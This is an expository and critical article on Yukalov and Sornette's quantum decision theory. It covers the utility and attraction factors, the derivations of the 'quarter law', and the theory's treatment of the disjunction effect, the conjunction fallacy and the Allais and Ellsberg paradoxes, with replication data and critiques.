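# Yukalov and Sornette's quantum decision theory and interference effects in choice

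## How the theory computes the probability of a choice

Quantum decision theory (QDT) is a mathematical model of how people choose between options. The physicists Vyacheslav Yukalov and Didier Sornette announced it in 2008 and have since extended it. In QDT, the probability that a person chooses an option is the sum of a utility factor and an attraction factor. The utility factor depends on how useful the option is. The attraction factor has the mathematical form of interference between waves, and Yukalov and Sornette interpret it as the effect of emotion, bias and context. Their main numerical prediction, the quarter law, is that the attraction factor has an average size of 1/4 when one knows nothing else about the people or the choice.

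Quantum decision theory borrows only the mathematics of quantum theory. In *Mathematical Structure of Quantum Decision Theory*, Yukalov and Sornette (2008) recount that Niels Bohr suggested in the 1930s that quantum techniques might describe thinking, and that John von Neumann remarked that a quantum measurement resembles a decision. But in *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, Yukalov and Sornette (2011) state that a decision maker need not be a quantum object. They draw a comparison with the theory of differential equations, which was first developed to describe the motion of planets and is now used in unrelated sciences. They use quantum mathematics to calculate with influences that nobody can list or measure, such as subconscious feelings, without modelling each one.

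### Expected utility and the cross term

The standard theory of rational choice, which von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing, ranks options by expected utility. For a lottery L that pays amounts x with probabilities p(x), this is

U(L) = Σ p(x) u(x),

where u(x) measures how much the amount x is worth to the person. If worth simply equals money, an 80% chance of 45 francs has an expected utility of 36 and a sure 30 francs has one of 30, so a rational person takes the gamble every time.

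Leonard Savage added a rule for choices under uncertainty, the sure-thing principle. Someone who prefers A to B if an event happens, and also prefers A to B if it does not happen, should prefer A without knowing which is the case. The rule follows from ordinary probability once "prefers" means "chooses with higher probability". Call the two ways the event can turn out X1 and X2. Then

P(A) = P(A|X1) P(X1) + P(A|X2) P(X2),

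and the same holds for B. If A has the larger probability under X1 and under X2, it has the larger weighted average too. Experimenters have nevertheless reported groups whose majority reverses when the event is unknown, and Yukalov and Sornette built QDT largely to account for such reversals.

Quantum theory has a different rule for combining routes to the same outcome. Each route carries an amplitude, a complex number with a size and an angle. When nothing reveals which route nature took, physicists add the amplitudes first and square the size of the sum afterwards:

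|α1 + α2|² = |α1|² + |α2|² + 2 |α1| |α2| cos Δ,

where Δ is the angle between the two amplitudes. The two squares are the ordinary probabilities of the routes. The cross term at the end has no counterpart in ordinary probability, and it can raise or lower the total. In the double-slit experiment it produces the bright and dark fringes on the screen, and it disappears when a detector records which slit each particle passed through.

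### Two actions and two modes

Suppose a person must choose between A and B while an uncertain event can turn out as X1 or X2. Yukalov and Sornette call each option, with the uncertainty left in, a prospect, and they call the ways the event can turn out the prospect's modes. The two options and two outcomes combine into four elementary possibilities: AX1, AX2, BX1 and BX2. They assign each possibility a direction in a Hilbert space (a vector space with complex coordinates), and the four directions are at right angles to each other.

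A vector in this space, the strategic state, stands for the person's state of mind:

|s⟩ = c1|AX1⟩ + c2|AX2⟩ + c3|BX1⟩ + c4|BX2⟩,

where the squared sizes of the four coefficients add up to 1. Each prospect is also a vector, but it has components only along its own action:

|A⟩ = a1|AX1⟩ + a2|AX2⟩ and |B⟩ = b1|BX1⟩ + b2|BX2⟩.

The weights a and b express how strongly each mode figures in the prospect. The probability of choosing A is the squared overlap between the prospect and the strategic state. One multiplies matching coordinates (taking the complex conjugate of the prospect's), adds the products and squares the size of the result:

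p(A) = |⟨A|s⟩|² = |ā1c1 + ā2c2|².

This is a squared sum of two amplitudes, so it contains a cross term. Writing p(AX1) for |a1c1|² and p(AX2) for |a2c2|² gives the central formula of the theory:

p(A) = f(A) + q(A),

f(A) = p(AX1) + p(AX2),

q(A) = 2 cos(Δ) √(p(AX1) p(AX2)).

Here f is the utility factor and q the attraction factor. Suppose p(AX1) and p(AX2) are both 0.3, while p(BX1) and p(BX2) are both 0.2. Ordinary probability then gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. If cos Δ is −0.5 for A, its attraction factor is −0.3 and its probability falls to 0.3. If cos Δ is 0.75 for B, its attraction factor is +0.3 and its probability rises to 0.7. Yukalov and Sornette interpret these probabilities as the fractions of a large group that choose each option. In this example, most people would choose A if they knew which of X1 and X2 was true, but most choose B when they don't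 know, which violates the sure-thing principle.

Interference needs at least two modes, so a prospect with a single, settled mode has q = 0. A plain choice between two lotteries involves no outside event to supply the modes, so Yukalov and Sornette (2014), in *Manipulating decision making of typical agents*, use the person's attitudes instead. The person may trust the set-up and their own judgement, or may distrust them, and these two attitudes serve as X1 and X2. Almost any decision can then involve interference, but nobody observes these modes, so nobody can compute q for a lottery from the formula above.

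### The alternation law and a ceiling on q

In the two-option example, the attraction factors were −0.3 and +0.3. Yukalov and Sornette prove in general that the attraction factors q of all options sum to zero, a result they call interference alternation. If the probabilities p and the utility factors f each sum to 1 over the options, subtracting the second sum from the first leaves Σq = 0.

The alternation law depends entirely on the two assumptions. The Hilbert space guarantees neither, because the prospect vectors have no fixed length. Yukalov and Sornette (2009), in *Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory*, deliberately leave those lengths free, arguing that fixing both the lengths and the probabilities could produce contradictory conditions. For example, if all four coefficients of the strategic state equal 1/2 and all the weights equal 1/√2, then p(A) and p(B) are both 1/2,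 but f(A) and f(B) are only 1/4 each, and both attraction factors are +1/4. The probabilities sum to 1, but the alternation law fails. For the law to hold, the utility factors must also sum to 1, which restricts the permitted weights and angles.

*Inconclusive quantum measurements and decisions under uncertainty* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2016) argues for the second requirement from the principle that quantum theory must turn into classical theory when interference vanishes. If q goes to zero, p becomes f, so f has to be a proper set of probabilities. This is a reasonable demand on a model of choice, but it means that the alternation law comes from a condition placed on the model. Interference alone would allow q to be positive for both options.

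The two-mode formula also limits the size of the attraction factor, which matters for everything Yukalov and Sornette later do with the number 1/4. For any two non-negative numbers x and y, 2√(xy) is at most x + y. Applied to p(AX1) and p(AX2), this means the size of q(A) cannot exceed f(A), and the same holds for q(B) and f(B). With two options, the alternation law makes q(A) and q(B) equal in size, so neither can be larger than the smaller utility factor. So |q| can never exceed 1/2, and it can reach 1/4 only if both options have a utility factor of at least 1/4.

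Yukalov and Sornette usually state a much wider range for the interference term, from −1 to 1, and their method for estimating choices does not enforce the ceiling. A 2014 paper of theirs estimates probabilities by adding 1/4 to the utility factor of the more attractive option, subtracting 1/4 from that of the other, and setting any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. If the more attractive option has f = 0.1, it gets a probability of 0.35, although two-mode interference can at most double f, to 0.2. The same paper applies this method to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the utility factor of cooperating is about 0.10 and there are two modes, because the other player either cooperates or defects. More modes would raise the ceiling, since with M of them p can reach M times f.

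### The utility factor

The coefficients and angles in these formulas are not things an experimenter can measure, and in practice the authors obtain f by other means. Where an experiment includes groups who knew how the event turned out, they use the ordinary weighted average of those groups' choices. For lotteries they use a ratio. When the expected utilities U1 and U2 of two lotteries are positive,

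f(L1) = U1/(U1 + U2),

and when both are negative they put the reciprocals of |U1| and |U2| in place of U1 and U2, so that the larger loss gets the smaller share. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this kind of proportional rule in 1959. It is a long way from expected utility theory proper. The gamble worth 36 and the sure 30 get utility factors of 0.55 and 0.45, so nearly half of a perfectly unemotional population would take the inferior option.

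The ratio also depends on where one sets zero. Adding 100 francs to every payoff in the example leaves the difference between the options at 6 but changes the utility factors to 0.51 and 0.49. If worth equals money, expected utility theory ranks the options the same way in both versions.

In 2016 Yukalov and Sornette derived a more flexible version that raises each expected utility to a power before taking the ratio. Another flexible version, in Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, multiplies each share in the ratio by e^(βU) and then rescales the shares to sum to 1. Yukalov and Yukalova call β the belief parameter and interpret it as the person's belief that the decision procedure is fair. Setting β to 0 gives the plain ratio. Raising it to 0.1 increases the probability of choosing the gamble in the example from 0.55 to 0.69. As β grows without limit, the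 probability of choosing the better lottery approaches 1, as in expected utility theory. The predictions described as free of fitted parameters use β = 0.

### Where the quarter comes from

With f fixed in this way, q remains to be determined. If q were defined as the observed share minus f, the formula p = f + q would match any data. Yukalov and Sornette write in their 2011 paper that interference terms merely postulated and fitted to experiments "would have no scientific value". They therefore fix q in advance, using psychological assumptions such as uncertainty aversion (people avoid options whose outcomes or odds are unknown) to set its sign and the quarter law to set its size. The law concerns averages over many people or many choices. For one person on one occasion, they treat q as random.

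Yukalov and Sornette have derived 1/4 in several ways. The arithmetic used below to test those derivations does not come from their papers.

The 2011 derivation for two options starts from the formula for q, with each joint probability written out:

q(A) = 2 cos(Δ) √(P(A|X1) P(X1) P(A|X2) P(X2)).

Without further information, Yukalov and Sornette assume that the size of cos Δ and each of the four probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each then has an average of 1/2, and inserting these averages gives 2 × 1/2 × √(1/16) = 1/4.

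But the average of a formula generally differs from the formula applied to averages, and the square root makes them differ here. For a variable uniform between 0 and 1, the average of the square root is 2/3, while the square root of the average is about 0.71. If all four probabilities vary independently, the average size of q is (2/3)⁴ = 16/81, or about 0.20. P(X1) and P(X2) must sum to 1, however, which lowers the average to π/18, or about 0.17. Both figures assume that the cosine of the angle Δ is uniform. It is no less natural to assume that Δ itself is uniform, which raises them to about 0.25 and 0.22. Of these, 0.25 matches the quarter law, but it comes from the calculation that lets P(X1) and P(X2) sum to something other than 1.

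The alternation law adds another problem for this derivation. It requires q(A) and q(B) to have the same size, so neither can exceed the smaller of the two options' maximum interference. Under the paper's own priors, with P(A|X1), P(A|X2) and P(X1) uniform and independent, the average size of q is then at most π²/48, about 0.21, whatever the angles. A two-mode model that obeys the alternation law therefore cannot have an average of 1/4 under these priors.

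To extend the result beyond two options, Yukalov and Sornette drop the formula in the same paper and treat the size of q as a random number between 0 and 1 with an unknown distribution. In one limiting case, the distribution is concentrated at zero, so nobody's choice shows any interference and the average is 0. In the other, the distribution is uniform over the whole interval and the average is 1/2. They model the unknown distribution as an equal mixture of the two, which gives an average of 1/4.

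Yukalov and Sornette justify the mixture only by saying that they know of no other limiting cases, which is no reason to weight these two equally. A weight w on the spike at 0 gives an average attraction factor of (1 − w)/2, which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. It is also unclear why a complete absence of interference should be a limiting case when its opposite, a spike at 1, is not. The derivation describes a population in which half the people choose by utility alone and the rest have attraction factors of every size up to 1, and nothing in the theory suggests such a population.

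Later papers let q, sign included, vary uniformly between −1 and 1, so its density is 1/2 throughout that range. In *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences*, Yukalov and Sornette (2013) integrate q times this density over the positive half of the range to get +1/4 and over the negative half to get −1/4. They present 1/4 as the average absolute value of the attraction factor.

If the attraction factor q has a uniform density between −1 and 1, the integral of q times its density over positive values is 1/4, which is half the average size of q. That average is 1/2 because the positive and negative values each contribute 1/4. The average among positive values alone is also 1/2, because they make up only half the population and the integral must be divided by that share. On either reading, representing ignorance by a uniform density would yield a "half law".

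The 2016 paper gives what it calls probably the simplest derivation, but it omits the same factor of 2 at a different step. It builds a distribution by placing one spike at q and another at −q for every option, then dividing by the number of options. The total weight between −1 and 1 is therefore 2, but the paper sets it to 1. With the correct total, the uniform density is 1 and the paper's integral for the average size of q equals 1/2.

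Yukalov and Sornette defended the value of 1/4 in 2014 by pointing out that it does not depend on the uniform density. A family of symmetric beta distributions also gives 1/4, as do a quadratic and a triangular distribution. This is correct for the positive half-integral. These examples all give 1/4 because they distribute the size of q symmetrically around 1/2, which makes its average 1/2 and the half-integral half of that. A density that favours small attraction factors, such as 1 − |q|, gives an average size of 1/3 and a half-integral of 1/6.

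A more recent argument is stronger and does not use quantum theory. Yukalov (2022), in *Quantification of emotions in decision making*, observes that if p and f both lie between 0 and 1, then q must lie between −f and 1 − f. For an attractive option, q lies between 0 and 1 − f, and the midpoint is (1 − f)/2. For an unattractive option, q lies between −f and 0, and the midpoint is −f/2. With no information about f, he sets f to 1/2, which makes the midpoints +1/4 and −1/4.

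When the utility factors are equal, 1/4 is a sensible guess for the size of q, because the favoured option's share then lies between 50% and 100%, with an average of 75%. When they are unequal, the same argument supports using the midpoint of the interval permitted for q. For an attractive option with f = 0.8, that interval runs from 0 to 0.2, so the midpoint is 0.1, and adding 1/4 would push the option's probability past 1. Averaging over all values of f does not settle the matter either, because the result depends on how one chooses to assume nothing about the choice. If one tosses a coin to decide whether the option is attractive and then draws q uniformly from the permitted interval, the average size of q is 1/4. If one instead treats every choice probability p as equally likely, it is 1/3.

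For more than two options, Yukalov and Sornette assume that the attraction factors are equally spaced, sum to zero and have an average absolute value of 1/4. The factors are then 3/8, 0 and −3/8 for three options, and 3/8, 1/8, −1/8 and −3/8 for four. *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory* (2018) refines this by making the typical size of the factors depend on how ambiguous a set of games is.

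The quantum formalism has become optional. In 2014 Yukalov and Sornette defended it because it yields the sum p = f + q automatically, whereas a theory without it would have to postulate the sum and the properties of both terms. In 2022 Yukalov made the sum an axiom. By 2026 Yukalov and Yukalova were calling quantum behaviour of the brain an unjustified assumption and Hilbert spaces "hardly applicable" to a classical brain. They motivated the sum with psychological and neurological evidence that emotion and reasoning act additively. This change leaves the alternation law and the quarter law intact, but it removes the formula for q in terms of modes and angles, along with the upper limit that kept interference below the smaller utility factor.

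## The disjunction effect and the conjunction fallacy

Yukalov and Sornette tested the quarter law on two experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir described people who accept an option when they know that an event has happened, and also when they know that it has not, but turn it down when they don't know whether it has. They called this pattern the disjunction effect.

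### The two-step gamble

In the first experiment, Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine that they had just played a gamble with even odds of winning $200 or losing $100, then offered them the same gamble again. Ninety-eight people answered three versions of the question, at least a week apart. The second gamble was accepted by 69% after a win, 59% after a loss, and only 36% when the result was unknown. When Tversky and Shafir gave each version to a separate group of 71 people, the figures were 69%, 57% and 38%.

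In QDT, accepting and refusing are two prospects, and "won" and "lost" are their modes. Each mode has a probability of 1/2, so

f(accept) = ½ × 0.69 + ½ × 0.59 = 0.64.

Subtracting 1/4 from f = 0.64 gives a predicted probability of 0.39. The observed share was 0.36, so the measured attraction factor is −0.28. For the separate groups, f is 0.63 and the predicted probability is 0.38, the same as the observed share.

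Yukalov and Sornette consider −0.28 indistinguishable from −0.25 because they allow such experiments a typical error of 20%, which here is only about one standard error. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos (2020), in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, tabulate how many of the 98 people gave each combination of answers, and their table implies a standard error of about 0.06 for q. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.40 to −0.16, so the data are also consistent with a "fifth law" or a "third law".

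The minus sign comes from uncertainty aversion, which Yukalov and Sornette interpret as a reluctance to act. They compare people facing uncertainty to a rabbit that sits motionless in front of a boa. The argument depends on this interpretation. Someone who refuses the second gamble knows no more about the first than someone who accepts it, so a dislike of not knowing would count equally against both answers. A minus sign for accepting requires assuming that uncertainty inhibits action and that refusing is not an action.

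### Students who paid to postpone

In the second experiment, it is harder to say which option is inaction. Students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a very cheap holiday in Hawaii, on an offer that expired the next day. The holiday was chosen by 54% of those who imagined they had passed, 57% of those who imagined they had failed, and 32% of those who imagined they did not yet know the result. Yukalov and Sornette again give each result a probability of 1/2, so f is 0.555 and the prediction is 0.305. The measured attraction factor is −0.235.

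They describe this as a choice between buying and not buying, but the students could also pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for two days, according to *Decision Making & Reasoning*, a set of lecture notes from Sacramento State. Eliaz and Schotter (2010) report in *Paying for confidence* that a majority of the students who did not know their result chose to delay. Since 32% bought, fewer than 18% can have turned the holiday down.

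Most of the people whom the QDT calculation counts as "not buying" therefore spent money to keep the chance to buy. Those who paid were hardly paralysed by uncertainty, though one could still call them averse to it, since they paid to decide after it had gone.

The close match to the quarter law also depends on merging two answers that the students could tell apart. If the three answers are treated as three prospects, Yukalov and Sornette's rule gives attraction factors of 3/8, 0 and −3/8. The predicted probability of buying is then 0.555 − 0.375 = 0.18 if buying is the least attractive option, and 0.555 if it is the middle one. Neither is close to the observed 0.32.

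### What group percentages can show

When a majority reverses in this way, Yukalov and Sornette infer that people have violated the sure-thing principle, and with it the ordinary rule for combining probabilities. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, reject both inferences. They imagine a population in which half the people would take the second gamble only if they knew they had won, and the other half only if they knew they had lost. The acceptance rate is then 50% after either a win or a loss, and zero when the result is unknown. No individual has violated the principle, because it applies only to people who would make the same choice in both cases. In QDT this population has f = 0.5 and q = −0.5, the largest possible attraction factor.

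The disjunction effect is also consistent with ordinary probability, because telling people a result changes what they know. Among people who don't know the result of the first gamble, some have in fact won, and the probability that they accept the second gamble can differ from the probability that people accept once they know they have won. The experimenter measures only the latter. The weighted average in the sure-thing argument therefore combines probabilities for people who know the result, and no theorem requires it to equal the probability for people who don't.

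Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive a condition that group data must satisfy if every individual obeys the sure-thing principle. Writing x for the share who accept in each version,

x(won) + x(lost) − 1 ≤ x(unknown) ≤ x(won) + x(lost).

For Tversky and Shafir's separate groups, the lower limit is 0.69 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.26, and the observed share was 0.38. For the holiday, the limit is 0.11 and the observed share was 0.32. Both shares are above the limit, so neither result shows that anyone was inconsistent. Paying $5 to wait is also sensible for any student whose plans depend on the exam result.

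Of the 98 people who answered all three versions, 26 accepted after a win and after a loss but refused when the result was unknown, and another four did the opposite, so 30 people broke the principle. Broekaert and colleagues caution against reading much into such counts, since each answer may be partly random. The data support this caution. If the three answers were unrelated, 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64, or 26%, of people would show the first pattern, and 27% did. The other seven combinations are also within about one percentage point of what independent answers would produce. The fall to 36% still needs explaining, but the count of individual violators adds little to it.

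Tversky and Shafir's data on the prisoner's dilemma are harder to reconcile with the principle. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, reported that many people defect when they know the other player's move, whichever it is, but cooperate when they don't know it. Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum Probabilistic Models Revisited*, list defection rates of 97% against a known defector, 84% against a known cooperator and 63% when the move was unknown. The condition above requires a rate of at least 81% when the move is unknown, so some players must have broken the principle, sampling error aside.

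At first sight this is another success for the quarter law. The utility factor of cooperating is the average of 3% and 16%, or 0.095, and adding 1/4 gives 0.345, close to the observed 0.37. But both numbers are above the ceiling on two-mode interference. In terms of the conditional probabilities, the ceiling is

p(A) ≤ (√(P(A|X1) P(X1)) + √(P(A|X2) P(X2)))² ≤ P(A|X1) + P(A|X2),

where the second step holds for any P(X1) and P(X2) that sum to 1. For cooperation the right-hand side is 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19, about half of what Shafir and Tversky observed.

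The same inequality, applied to both options, gives exactly the range that Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derived from the sure-thing principle. Any group result that two-mode interference can produce could therefore also come from a population in which everyone obeys the principle. The formula cannot produce the prisoner's dilemma result, which requires violations of the principle.

### Replications

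Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect in the gamble. In *The disjunction effect*, Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) repeated the gamble with the original stakes converted to Austrian schillings, with lower stakes, with the same people answering every version, and with real money. None of these experiments produced a significant effect. The table lists the 1992 data, one of these four experiments, one by Lambdin and Burdsal (2007), and those of Broekaert and colleagues. The last two columns give the results of the QDT calculation for each. Broekaert and colleagues varied the stakes, so the figures for their experiments refer to one payoff level.

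| Experiment | People | Accept after win | Accept after loss | Accept, result unknown | f | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, same people | 98 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| Tversky and Shafir, separate groups | 3 × 71 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.63 | −0.25 |
| Kühberger and colleagues, lower stakes | 35 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.59 | −0.16 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.555 | −0.165 |
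| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 94 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.555 | +0.045 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown result first | 415 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.61 | +0.09 |

Even without a disjunction effect, q can differ from zero. In the experiment with 35 people, the share who accepted without knowing the result lies between the two shares who accepted knowing it, so there is no disjunction effect in the usual sense. But it is 0.16 below the average of those two shares, so q is −0.16. The standard error is about 0.08, so this q is barely distinguishable from zero and not distinguishable from −1/4.

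The two largest samples are much more informative. When people answered the versions with known results first, the quarter law predicts that 42% will accept when the result is unknown, but 67% did. When the unknown result came first, it predicts 36%, but 70% accepted. Sampling error in groups of 400 cannot explain differences this large.

Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated both of the 1992 experiments with 890 people recruited online. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association between the version people see and their answer) to 1 (a perfect association). The holiday effect was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.37, compared with 0.22 in the original. The gamble effect was 0.11, down from 0.26, and its interval included zero. Having the same people answer all versions made little difference to either result. The holiday effect,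 in which most of the uncertain students wanted to postpone the decision, is therefore better supported than the gamble effect.

QDT can accommodate the failed replications only if q was close to zero in those groups, either because nobody's choice showed interference or because positive and negative terms cancelled across people. The theory gives no reason to expect this. The first result was still unknown and still had two modes, so the conditions for interference were the same as in 1992, and uncertainty aversion should have kept the terms from cancelling. Yukalov and Sornette could reply that 1/4 is an average over many different choices and that a single experiment may give any value. That would make the law consistent with the failed replications, but the agreement with the two experiments of 1992 would then be very weak evidence for it.

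### Reasons, confidence and other models

Tversky and Shafir explained the effect by the reasons people can give themselves for a choice. Someone who has won a gamble can risk part of the winnings, and someone who has lost can try to recover the loss. A student can take the holiday as a reward for passing or a consolation for failing. People who don't know the result have neither reason clearly in mind, so they hold back. As evidence, Tversky and Shafir showed that people follow the sure-thing principle once they notice what they would choose after each outcome.

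Yukalov and Sornette object that "reason" is too vague a notion to explain anything, since one can always invent a reason for the opposite choice. A winner may want to keep the money, a loser may fear a second loss, and someone who doesn't know the result may decide that it makes no difference and play again. This is a fair objection to the predicted direction of the effect, but the explanation by reasons also predicts when the effect should disappear, and Yukalov and Sornette accept the evidence that it does. They describe thinking through the outcomes as a kind of treatment that reduces aversion to uncertainty, and they suggest that distraction, food, drink or drugs might work too. Testing this could distinguish the two accounts, because a calming drink should make people more willing to gamble only if fear was deterring them.

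Eliaz and Schotter propose that people want to feel confident when they decide, and will pay to rule out bad news even if it could not change their choice. They hid a $20 prize in one of two boxes. Box A was certain to hold the prize in one state of the world and held it with a probability of 0.6 in the other, so A was the better choice either way. Still, 18 of 23 people paid 50 cents to learn the state before choosing. In a second group, people first said which box they would pick in each state, which on Tversky and Shafir's account should have removed the wish to know, but 11 of 21 still paid. Only one of 21 paid when the information came after the choice. A desire for confidence is a better explanation than paralysis for the students who paid to postpone, but it explains less about the gamble, where nobody could wait for the result.

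Bagassi and Macchi (2006), in *Pragmatic Approach to Decision Making under Uncertainty*, trace the disjunction effect to the wording of the gamble and holiday problems. They argue that both texts introduce goals irrelevant to the choice, and that the effect depends on those goals rather than on uncertainty. If they are right, explaining the effect would require neither fear of uncertainty nor interference between unknown outcomes.

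QDT also has several mathematical rivals, some of them quantum models. Moreira and Wichert compare it with a "quantum-like" approach that puts an interference term directly into the probability formula, with a dynamical model in which a quantum state evolves while the person deliberates, and with quantum versions of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilistic dependence between variables. All of them can reproduce violations of the sure-thing principle, and the practical question is how to choose the angles that control the interference. QDT sets the average effect in advance instead of fitting the angles, which makes it easier to test than a model with adjustable angles. Moreira and Wichert conclude that all the models they review can handle only very small decision problems, because the number of quantum parameters grows quickly as variables are added. They also note that classical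 models have the same growth problem.

Broekaert and colleagues made a more direct comparison using their own data from 1,119 people. They fitted a logistic regression based on the utility of the gamble, a Markov model and a quantum model. In the Markov model a person is always in a definite state of belief and intention and moves between such states at random, whereas in the quantum model the person has no definite state until they answer. The two models were otherwise built alike, with terms for context and for carry-over from earlier questions.

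The effect in these data depended on the order of the questions and on people's attitude to risk. Among the more risk-averse, those who saw the known results first showed the disjunction effect. Those who saw the unknown result first showed the reverse, accepting more often when they didn't know the result. Less risk-averse people showed neither pattern. The quantum model could reproduce these patterns, but the logistic and Markov models could not.

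This supports quantum models that differ from QDT in how they determine the sign of interference. The model of Broekaert and colleagues has parameters fitted to the data and can produce interference of either sign. In QDT the sign comes from uncertainty aversion, which should make q negative whatever the order of the questions. But q turned positive in one order, and it did so among cautious people, who would be expected to show the strongest aversion. Yukalov and Sornette allow the strategic state to carry a memory of earlier decisions, so their formalism can accommodate order effects, but they give no rule for predicting which order reverses the sign.

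### The conjunction fallacy

Yukalov and Sornette use the same negative term to explain the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In a problem by Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

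In QDT, let A be "bank teller", X1 "feminist" and X2 "not a feminist". Someone who judges whether Linda is a bank teller leaves the second trait open, so the two modes interfere:

p(A) = p(AX1) + p(AX2) + q(A).

The fallacy occurs when p(A) is smaller than p(AX1). Subtracting p(AX1) from both sides shows that this happens when q is negative and |q| > p(AX2). Uncertainty about whether Linda is a feminist must therefore lower the judged probability of "bank teller" by more than the probability that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. This seems easy to satisfy, since few people imagine her as a bank teller who isn't a feminist.

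To test the explanation, Yukalov and Sornette reanalysed 28 tests from Shafir, Smith and Osherson's *Typicality and reasoning fallacies* (1990). Students read a short description of a person and rated how well a single trait and a pair of traits fitted the person. The two traits were compatible in 14 tests (for example, chess player and professor) and incompatible in the other 14 (for example, bird watcher and truck driver).

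For the compatible pairs, the average rating was 0.537 for the single trait and 0.567 for the pair, which Yukalov and Sornette consider equal within a 20% error. They argue that one compatible trait almost guarantees the other, so there is no uncertainty and no interference. This argument is hard to accept for their own example, since most chess players are not professors.

The incompatible pairs showed a clear fallacy, with averages of 0.22 for the single trait and 0.346 for the pair. Yukalov and Sornette report an average attraction factor of −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and count this as agreement with the quarter law. However, the calculation assumes that the first trait has a probability of exactly 1/2 whether or not the person has the second. The two joint probabilities then always add up to 1/2, and

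q(A) = p(A) − 1/2.

The rating of the pair, which is what makes the judgement a fallacy, no longer appears in the calculation. Any 14 traits with an average rating near 0.25 would confirm the quarter law in this way, even if nobody had committed the fallacy.

The assumption also conflicts with one of the 14 tests. If the first trait has a probability of 1/2 given the second, the probability of having both can't exceed 1/2. But the students put the probability that the person was both a knitter and a correspondent at 0.58, which would require the probability of being a correspondent to be 1.16.

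Without the assumption, the ratings set only a lower limit on the size of the interference. Since p(AX2) cannot be negative, |q| must be at least 0.346 − 0.22, or about 0.13 on average. This limit is compatible with 1/4 and many other values.

Yukalov and Sornette also draw a new prediction from their account, that the conjunction fallacy should always come with a disjunction effect. They add a second option B, declining to judge the first trait, and assume that A and B would be equally likely if the second trait were known. The alternation law then gives B the opposite attraction factor, so

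p(B) = p(A) + 2|q|.

With |q| = 0.28, 22% of people would make the judgement and 78% would decline. In 2011 Yukalov and Sornette knew of no experiment that had tested for both effects together. The students in Shafir, Smith and Osherson's experiment could not decline, so a test would need a new design. Some groups would learn whether the person has the second trait, and another group would not.

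## The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes

Yukalov and Sornette use the same sum of a utility factor and an attraction factor to explain two older problems for expected utility theory, published by Maurice Allais in 1953 and Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. Allais gave people the odds of every prize, whereas Ellsberg left some of the odds unknown. In each problem, most people make a pair of choices that no expected-utility maximiser could make.

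### Why expected utility rules these choices out

Allais offered two choices, with prizes in millions. The names of the lotteries are for reference only.

| Choice | Lottery | Nothing | 1 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sure million | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First | Mixed gamble | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Second | 5-million ticket | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Second | 1-million ticket | 89% | 11% | 0% |

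Most people prefer the sure million to the mixed gamble. If they maximise expected utility, then u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), which simplifies to

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Most people also prefer the 5-million ticket to the 1-million ticket, which requires

0.11u(1) < 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

No utility function satisfies both, however cautious the person is.

The common preferences violate the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. Suppose a coin toss gives you the sure million on heads and the 5-million ticket on tails. Your chances are then 50% of 1 million, 5% of 5 million and 45% of nothing. A toss between the mixed gamble and the 1-million ticket gives the same chances. The axiom implies that someone with the common preferences should strictly prefer the first toss to the second, even though the two are the same lottery.

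In one version of Ellsberg's problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People win a prize if they draw a red ball, and most choose to draw from the known urn. When black wins instead, most still choose the known urn. Either choice alone would be reasonable for someone who suspected that the unknown urn held fewer than 50 balls of the winning colour, but the two choices together are inconsistent. If r is the share of red balls that someone expects in the unknown urn, choosing the known urn for red implies that r is below 1/2, and choosing it for black implies that r is above 1/2.

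### The inequalities

In QDT, a majority prefers option A to option B when

f(A) − f(B) > q(B) − q(A).

To apply this to Allais's problem, Yukalov and Sornette assume that the mixed gamble is less attractive than the sure million because it is more uncertain. They treat the two tickets as equally uncertain and give them equal attraction factors, so the 5-million ticket must win on utility. They also use the fact behind the coin tosses: for each prize, the probabilities in the sure million and the 5-million ticket add up to the same total as those in the other two lotteries. It follows that the mixed gamble's lead in utility over the sure million equals the 5-million ticket's lead over the 1-million ticket. Both common choices are then possible if

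0 ≤ f(mixed gamble) − f(sure million) < q(sure million) − q(mixed gamble).

If every q is zero, nothing satisfies this condition, and Allais's contradiction returns.

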